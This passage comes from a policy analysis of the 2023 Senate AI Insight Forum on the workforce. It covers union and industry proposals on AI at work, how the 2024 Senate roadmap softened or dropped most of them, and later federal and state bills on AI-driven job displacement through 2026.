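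The software also caused trouble because it didn't account for how tiring each room was. When a guest leaves, the housekeeper has to change all the linen and clean thoroughly, but a room where the guest is staying another night needs much less work. Housekeepers who can choose usually alternate between the two to rest their muscles. Some of the recorded schedules put the more tiring rooms together at the start of the shift.

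UNITE HERE picked these cases to make its point, and it did not say how common they were or whether injuries rose after hotels installed the software. Still, they expose a gap in Accenture's rule. The housekeeper is a human in the loop, since she does all the cleaning, and the list of rooms contains no factual error for her to catch, but she isn't allowed to change the order of the rooms. The union blamed managers' choices about how to configure the software, so a hotel could fix the problem without giving up the software.

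UNITE HERE wanted systems to explain their suggestions and let workers reorder tasks. It also wanted workers to receive regular training and be able to inspect and correct the records, which can reach 5,000 cells of data a month for a full-time housekeeper. It wanted a government agency to certify technology used in hiring, evaluation and dismissal, and a human to make the final decision.

As Salaam described it, the CWA's proposed right of appeal to a human would cover the public as well as workers. An appeal comes after the decision, so it would suit a disciplinary penalty better than a badly planned shift. Some CWA contracts already limited how much managers could monitor calls and required them to use monitoring for coaching, not discipline. The union also wanted employers to collect no more data about workers than they needed.

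The United Food and Commercial Workers, whose members include grocery and meatpacking workers, made a similar complaint about scheduling. Lyons (2023), in *Statement of Rachel Lyons*, described central systems that set hours for a whole chain and that store managers often could not change. These systems match staff so closely to demand that cashiers lose the quiet spells in which their wrists could recover. She asked for laws guaranteeing predictable schedules and a minimum number of workers per self-checkout machine.

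Lyons also described what happened after the supermarket chain Kroger introduced a central payroll system in 2022. Some employees went weeks without pay, and one went more than three months. Local managers had previously been able to correct such mistakes, but now the union had to pursue them through grievances and the courts. Nothing in her account suggests that the payroll system used AI, so the case is better evidence of what happens when a company takes away local managers' power to fix errors.

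### Bargaining and the burden of proof

A right to override software applies only after an employer installs it, and most of the unions also wanted a say in whether and how it was installed. The CWA asked Congress to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions. An employer would then have to negotiate in good faith before introducing a system, but would not have to reach an agreement.

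UNITE HERE's contracts for more than half of its members already required employers to negotiate over new technology, and the union had held such negotiations at over a hundred worksites. Winning those clauses sometimes took a strike or the threat of one, and almost 4,000 casino workers in Detroit were on strike on the day of the forum, with technology among their demands. The union therefore backed the PRO Act, a bill to make organising easier. Without such a law, bargaining rights over AI would do little for the great majority of private-sector workers in the United States, who have no union.

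National Nurses United went furthest. Castillo (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, asked for the right to bargain over whether to use AI, as well as over its effects, and for a legal right for nurses to override the AI. She also wanted Congress to apply the precautionary principle, under which a hospital or developer would have to prove a system safe and effective for a particular group of patients before it was used on them. Hospitals and developers would both be liable for harm.

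She supported this with the example of a warning system for sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers tested it and found that it missed 67 per cent of cases. This is a strong argument for independent testing before a system spreads, but it is less helpful for deciding how accurate a system must be, because Castillo did not say how many cases nurses and doctors miss without the software. She also wrote that no AI could be tuned finely enough to predict the right treatment for an individual patient. If regulators took that view, most clinical systems could never pass, including some that might save lives.

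The electrical workers' union was the most optimistic. Keyser (2023), in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum*, thought machines might fully automate some routine tasks within decades, such as bending the metal pipes that carry wiring. But AI needs data centres and a larger power grid, and his members build both, so his union had less reason to worry about AI than one representing supermarket cashiers. He wanted stronger bargaining rights, protection from intrusive monitoring, and public policy that drew on the apprenticeships his union runs with electrical contractors.

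After hearing the unions at the forum, Robert Atkinson worried that they would oppose any AI that eliminates jobs. He thought this would hurt workers by holding back productivity. In his article for ITIF, he praised Sweden's unions and said one of their leaders had told him that they fear old technology, not new. His worry fits some of the proposals. Requiring a fixed number of workers per self-checkout machine would preserve jobs whether or not customers needed the help, and Lyons also asked about setting a minimum number of jobs per employer. But his worry does not fit the position of Keyser or of UNITE HERE, which was working with a company that uses AI to match hospitality workers with extra shifts at union wages. Swedish unions probably fear new technology less partly because Swedes who lose their jobs get much more help than Americans do. Atkinson agreed that Americans need more help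 too.

Accenture and the unions both wanted workers to be paid while they learned on the job, and both wanted a person to catch AI's mistakes. Accenture and the CWA also favoured tools that help call-centre staff find information. But Accenture left it to employers to choose the tools, design the training and decide who was worth retraining, while the unions wanted a share in those decisions. UNITE HERE, for instance, asked for federal money for training centres that unions and employers run together, and Accenture's later requests to the House would send more federal training money through employers.

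### When retraining fails

Joint training centres and a right to override software do not provide an income to people who have lost their jobs. Gaspard (2023), in *Patrick Gaspard’s Statement for the Senate AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, discussed that problem at greater length than any of the unions. He argued that existing federal help, such as Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers harmed by imports, had long covered too few people and paid them too little.

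He wanted people in threatened occupations to be able to start full-time, paid training before they lost their jobs. Unemployment insurance would pay more, last long enough for retraining, and cover independent contractors. The government would act as employer of last resort in regions with too few jobs. Congress might also have to change the tax system if income shifted from wages to the owners of AI. He rejected a universal basic income as the main response because politicians could use it to justify cutting other programmes, and because it would not replace the dignity that many people find in work. Korinek, by contrast, had favoured universal payments.

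Gaspard's first preference was to spread the available work among more people. He took the idea from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which established the 40-hour week partly so that employers would hire more workers. One modern version is worksharing. A company with 100 employees that needs a fifth less labour could put them all on a four-day week instead of dismissing 20, and the state would pay each employee a fifth of the weekly unemployment benefit. Only about half the states had active worksharing schemes during the pandemic, even though the federal government covered the cost of the benefits.

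Gaspard did not estimate the cost of any of his proposals. The cost of worksharing depends on how long the shortage of work lasts. In a recession, the hours eventually come back and the state's payments stop. If AI permanently removed a fifth of the work, either the state would have to keep paying or employees would have to live on four-fifths of their wages. Gaspard hoped instead for a four-day week at full pay, and pointed to early trials in which productivity had held up. For that to happen, employers would have to agree to use the gains from AI to shorten hours instead of cutting payroll.

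## What the Senate roadmap took from the forum

Schumer closed the workforce forum by concluding that government must help create guardrails "to prevent job displacement and protect workers' rights" and must fund education and training in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). He also concluded that the country should keep attracting skilled immigrants in those fields, let them stay, and give them the same workplace rights as Americans. He argued that guardrails would also prevent a public backlash that could hold back American AI, an argument close to Accenture's own case for government action.

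According to the HR Policy Association, Schumer acknowledged during the discussion that a programme like trade adjustment assistance was needed to help workers who lose their jobs to AI and other new technologies. Under the Trade Act of 1974, trade adjustment assistance pays for retraining, and provides an income during it, for people who lose their jobs because of imports. Workers petition the Labor Department, which decides whether trade was responsible. By the time of the forum, the department had been unable to approve new petitions for more than a year because Congress had let its authority lapse in July 2022.

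An AI version would need a test that is harder to apply. Officials can compare a factory's sales with import figures, but an office that adopts an LLM may be cutting staff for several reasons at once. Schumer didn't mention the idea in his closing remarks, so the only evidence that he raised it is one sentence from an employers' group.

### A guide for committees

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap in May 2024, six months after the forum. They drew on all nine forums, which more than 150 experts had attended, to identify areas of consensus that they thought deserved bipartisan consideration. The roadmap has no legal force and only suggests what Senate committees, which write legislation, might work on.

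The workforce section fills less than two of the roadmap's 31 pages. It opens by noting wide agreement that workers, from manual staff to top executives, are worried about their jobs. Its recommendations follow, with the wording that determines how much each one would have Congress do.

| Subject | Operative words |
|---|---|
| Consulting employers, unions, civil society and others as AI is developed and deployed | "encourages" efforts to ensure this |
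| Considering the views of federal employees, the public and experts on AI that agencies buy or use | encourages committees "to explore ways" to ensure this |
| Training, retraining and upskilling private-sector workers | encourages "development of legislation", which "might include" incentives for businesses and employees |
| Long-term displacement by more capable AI | encourages "exploration" of the effects and possible solutions, and a policy framework in response |
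| Immigration of highly skilled STEM workers | encourages committees "to consider legislation" |
| Using AI in government and upskilling federal employees | "recognizes" the promise |
| Recruiting AI specialists into government | "recognizes" the opportunities; encourages committees "to consider ways" to use existing programmes |
| Measuring the effects of automation | "is encouraged by" an existing bill, S. 2138 |

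These verbs commit Congress to very little. A committee could hold one hearing on displacement, drop the subject, and still fairly say it had explored it. The senators asked directly for new legislation only in the line on training, where they gave examples of what a bill might contain but no budget or deadline.

The roadmap mentioned the Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act. Under the bill, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would have recorded how many jobs automation displaced and created, and which skills employers wanted. A new board would have advised the Labor Department on training.

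The senators were firmer about research money. They wanted federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a target from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. Most of the priorities they listed were for research, computer chips and government technology. They also listed technical education programmes at the National Science Foundation that Congress had authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act but not fully funded. Schumer had told the forum that the $32 billion covered training of this kind, but the senators did not specify in the roadmap how much would go to such training.

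The working group said it "supports a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", a firmer position than its language elsewhere about exploring and considering. The law would cover consent, security, data brokers and data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect no more personal data than it needs.

### How the participants' requests fared

| Request | Who made it | In the roadmap |
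|---|---|---|
| Reskilling | Accenture, Microsoft, UNITE HERE, Gaspard and others | Adopted, without a budget |
| Research funding | Accenture | Adopted, with the $32 billion target |
| National data policy | Accenture | Adopted in part, as a privacy law |
| Consultation of workers | Several unions | Softened to encouragement |
| A person to check or overrule AI | Accenture, National Nurses United, UNITE HERE | Softened: committees should "evaluate whether there is a need" for best practices |
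| Bargaining rights over AI | CWA, UNITE HERE, National Nurses United, electrical workers | Absent |
| Limits on workplace surveillance | CWA, electrical workers | Absent |
| Income support | Gaspard, Korinek | Absent |

The unions' biggest loss was the change from bargaining to consultation. The CWA's proposal would have required employers to negotiate in good faith before installing an AI system. An employer that only has to consult its staff can hear their objections and then install the system right away.

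The roadmap uses the word "surveillance" only in a passage about international data flows and the policies of Russia and China, although Schumer had made surveillance one of the subjects of the forum's first hour. A privacy law could still restrict what employers collect, but the senators wrote of "consumer data rights" and did not mention employees. The roadmap also omits Schumer's idea of adjustment assistance. The closest it comes is a vague request for "ways to combat disruptive workforce displacement".

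The working group had two members from each party and sought consensus. Republicans and Democrats disagree far more about stronger unions and larger benefits than about job training, which probably explains the gaps in the roadmap better than anything said at the forum.

Accenture did well by this count, but the overlap does not show that its statement influenced the senators. Its requests were so general that almost any roadmap would have matched them. Microsoft, Gaspard and several unions also wanted more training, so that recommendation would probably have been the same without Chakraborty. The $32 billion figure came from the commission, and Schumer said he had discussed it after the second forum, a week before the one Accenture attended. The roadmap lists everyone who attended but credits none of its workforce recommendations to a particular speaker. Evidence of influence would have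 to be more distinctive, such as a phrase or proposal that only Accenture had put forward, and the workforce section contains none.

### Reactions from unions and campaigners

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers and a guest at the first forum, welcomed the roadmap on the day it came out. In AFT's press release, she said it prepared the way for legislation in which workers would have "a seat at the table", and praised it for calling for transparency and explainability. Her reading was generous, since the senators had asked committees only to consider transparency legislation and to explore "if and when" a requirement to explain AI decisions might be necessary. Weingarten also wanted lawmakers to deal with displacement and push for good union jobs, but the roadmap contains no proposal on union jobs.

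Others had objected to the process before the workforce forum. On 24 October 2023, as the second forum began, 24 organisations wrote to Schumer asking him to put workers' rights at the centre of the debate. They wanted protection from surveillance, stronger rights to organise, and an end to policies that reward employers for replacing workers. *20+ Groups Tell Congress*, a press release from Turkopticon, which represents online workers who train AI models, described the forums as "secretive and industry-friendly" and noted that the second forum's guest list had 12 industry executives and one labour leader. "Industry-friendly" describes the workforce forum poorly, since unions outnumbered companies there by five to four, but the thin record of Chakraborty's remarks supports the complaint about secrecy.

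The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group defended its approach in the roadmap. The senators wrote that because AI does not fall neatly under any one committee, they had tried to give the whole Senate a common understanding and leave the legislation to the usual committees. They added that their list was not exhaustive.

In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), a coalition wrote that "the Senate has yet to consider comprehensive legislation". The signatories included the CWA and the United Food and Commercial Workers, both of which had spoken at the workforce forum. The coalition credited individual members of Congress for bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour data.

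Businesses found the smaller bills easy to support. In 2026, Google endorsed several bipartisan proposals on AI and work, and endorsed eight more on 11 June, saying they would expand training and support workers.

### Bills to measure the problem

The automation-data bill named in the roadmap lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without passing it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same month, and with it the federal work on job displacement that Schumer had praised before the forum. One idea from another part of the roadmap became law in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The act is the only enacted measure in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated in August 2026.

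Members of Congress continued to propose bills on AI and jobs after the roadmap, and GovAI's policy brief *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills concentrated on collecting better data and supporting training, the two workforce subjects on which the roadmap had been most specific. GovAI questioned whether anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and whether pilots and grants could grow fast enough if job losses came quickly.

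The most detailed of the six is the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, S. 3339, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced on 3 December 2025. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and senators from both parties have joined him. According to the text in AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, the bill would:

- add questions about AI to five federal surveys of businesses and workers;
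- set up a research hub in the Labor Department and let companies share data voluntarily;
- require employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations, two, four and eight years ahead, and later score them for accuracy;
- require employers to state in mass-layoff notices when AI was "a substantial factor", with an estimate of the share of losses it caused and an account of any retraining they had tried first.

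The layoff notices would be the most direct check yet on claims like Accenture's, but an employer that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no mass layoff to report. The notices would also miss slower hiring of young workers, the pattern with the strongest evidence, though the surveys and forecasts might pick it up.

The bill also revives the idea of adjustment assistance, but only calls for a study of it. The Labor Department would have two years to publish a study of a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program", drawing on lessons from the trade scheme. The study would cover who should qualify, what evidence they would need, and what the programme would cost. The bill authorises $1 million for this study and $53.5 million in total over five years, which is enough to measure the problem but not to support many people through it.

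The Senate subcommittee on employment and workplace safety, where Morley Ryan testified in 2023, held further hearings on AI and work in September 2024 and on 29 July 2026. The 2026 hearing gave Banks and Hickenlooper a chance to promote their bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that the witnesses mostly played down mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce board for Indianapolis, made much the same argument as Accenture, that AI "is reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing". He also warned, as Accenture had not, about the loss of entry-level jobs in which people learn to do senior ones.

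Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, gave the best argument for better statistics. According to Rev's transcript, *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*, she said the share of firms reporting AI use jumped from 10 to 17 per cent as soon as the Census Bureau broadened one survey question in November 2025. She also cited a Census survey in which about 95 per cent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure counts firms rather than jobs, and a few large employers could account for many losses. She thought the evidence on young workers was mixed, because hiring in many exposed occupations had begun to fall in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

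Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes skills-based hiring, discussed which workers would find it hardest to replace a lost job. *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions Experts on How to Protect American Workers* (2026), from Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office, quotes his figure that workers of colour make up 49 per cent of customer service representatives, the occupation Accenture had used to reassure the senators.

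S. 3339 had made no formal progress by then. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) shows that the bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee the day Banks introduced it, and lists no amendments since.

### State laws and a tax on AI companies

With no federal law on AI at work, states were free to write their own. In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to override state AI laws, Trump issued an executive order intended to restrain them. His administration later proposed national legislation that would do the same. The coalition led by the Economic Policy Institute objected that this would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones. It wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

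On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft that tried to combine national rules with some protection for workers. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips told employers in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026) that the draft would override state laws and affect how they manage layoffs and treat workers who raise concerns about AI. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups within ten days, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

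Democratic senators meanwhile returned to the question of who pays when people lose their jobs, which the roadmap had avoided. In September 2026 Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed that the companies gaining most from AI should pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. A list of endorsements from Kelly's office, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), includes Weingarten and the president of the Teamsters union.

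Ron Wyden of Oregon followed on 23 October with the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, co-sponsored by Schumer, by now minority leader. The bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend them to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 per cent, and create an allowance for gig workers and others the present system excludes. It also contains something close to the programme Schumer reportedly called for in 2023. Blake (2026) explains in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that people who lose their jobs to technological change could receive "transition wages" for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain. She also cites a report that income support could last up to two years. A separate Wyden proposal would tax data centres to help fund aid to workers.

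Blake expected the benefits bill to face long odds in a Republican-controlled Finance Committee. It also has little time, since S. 3339, like any other bill, will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.
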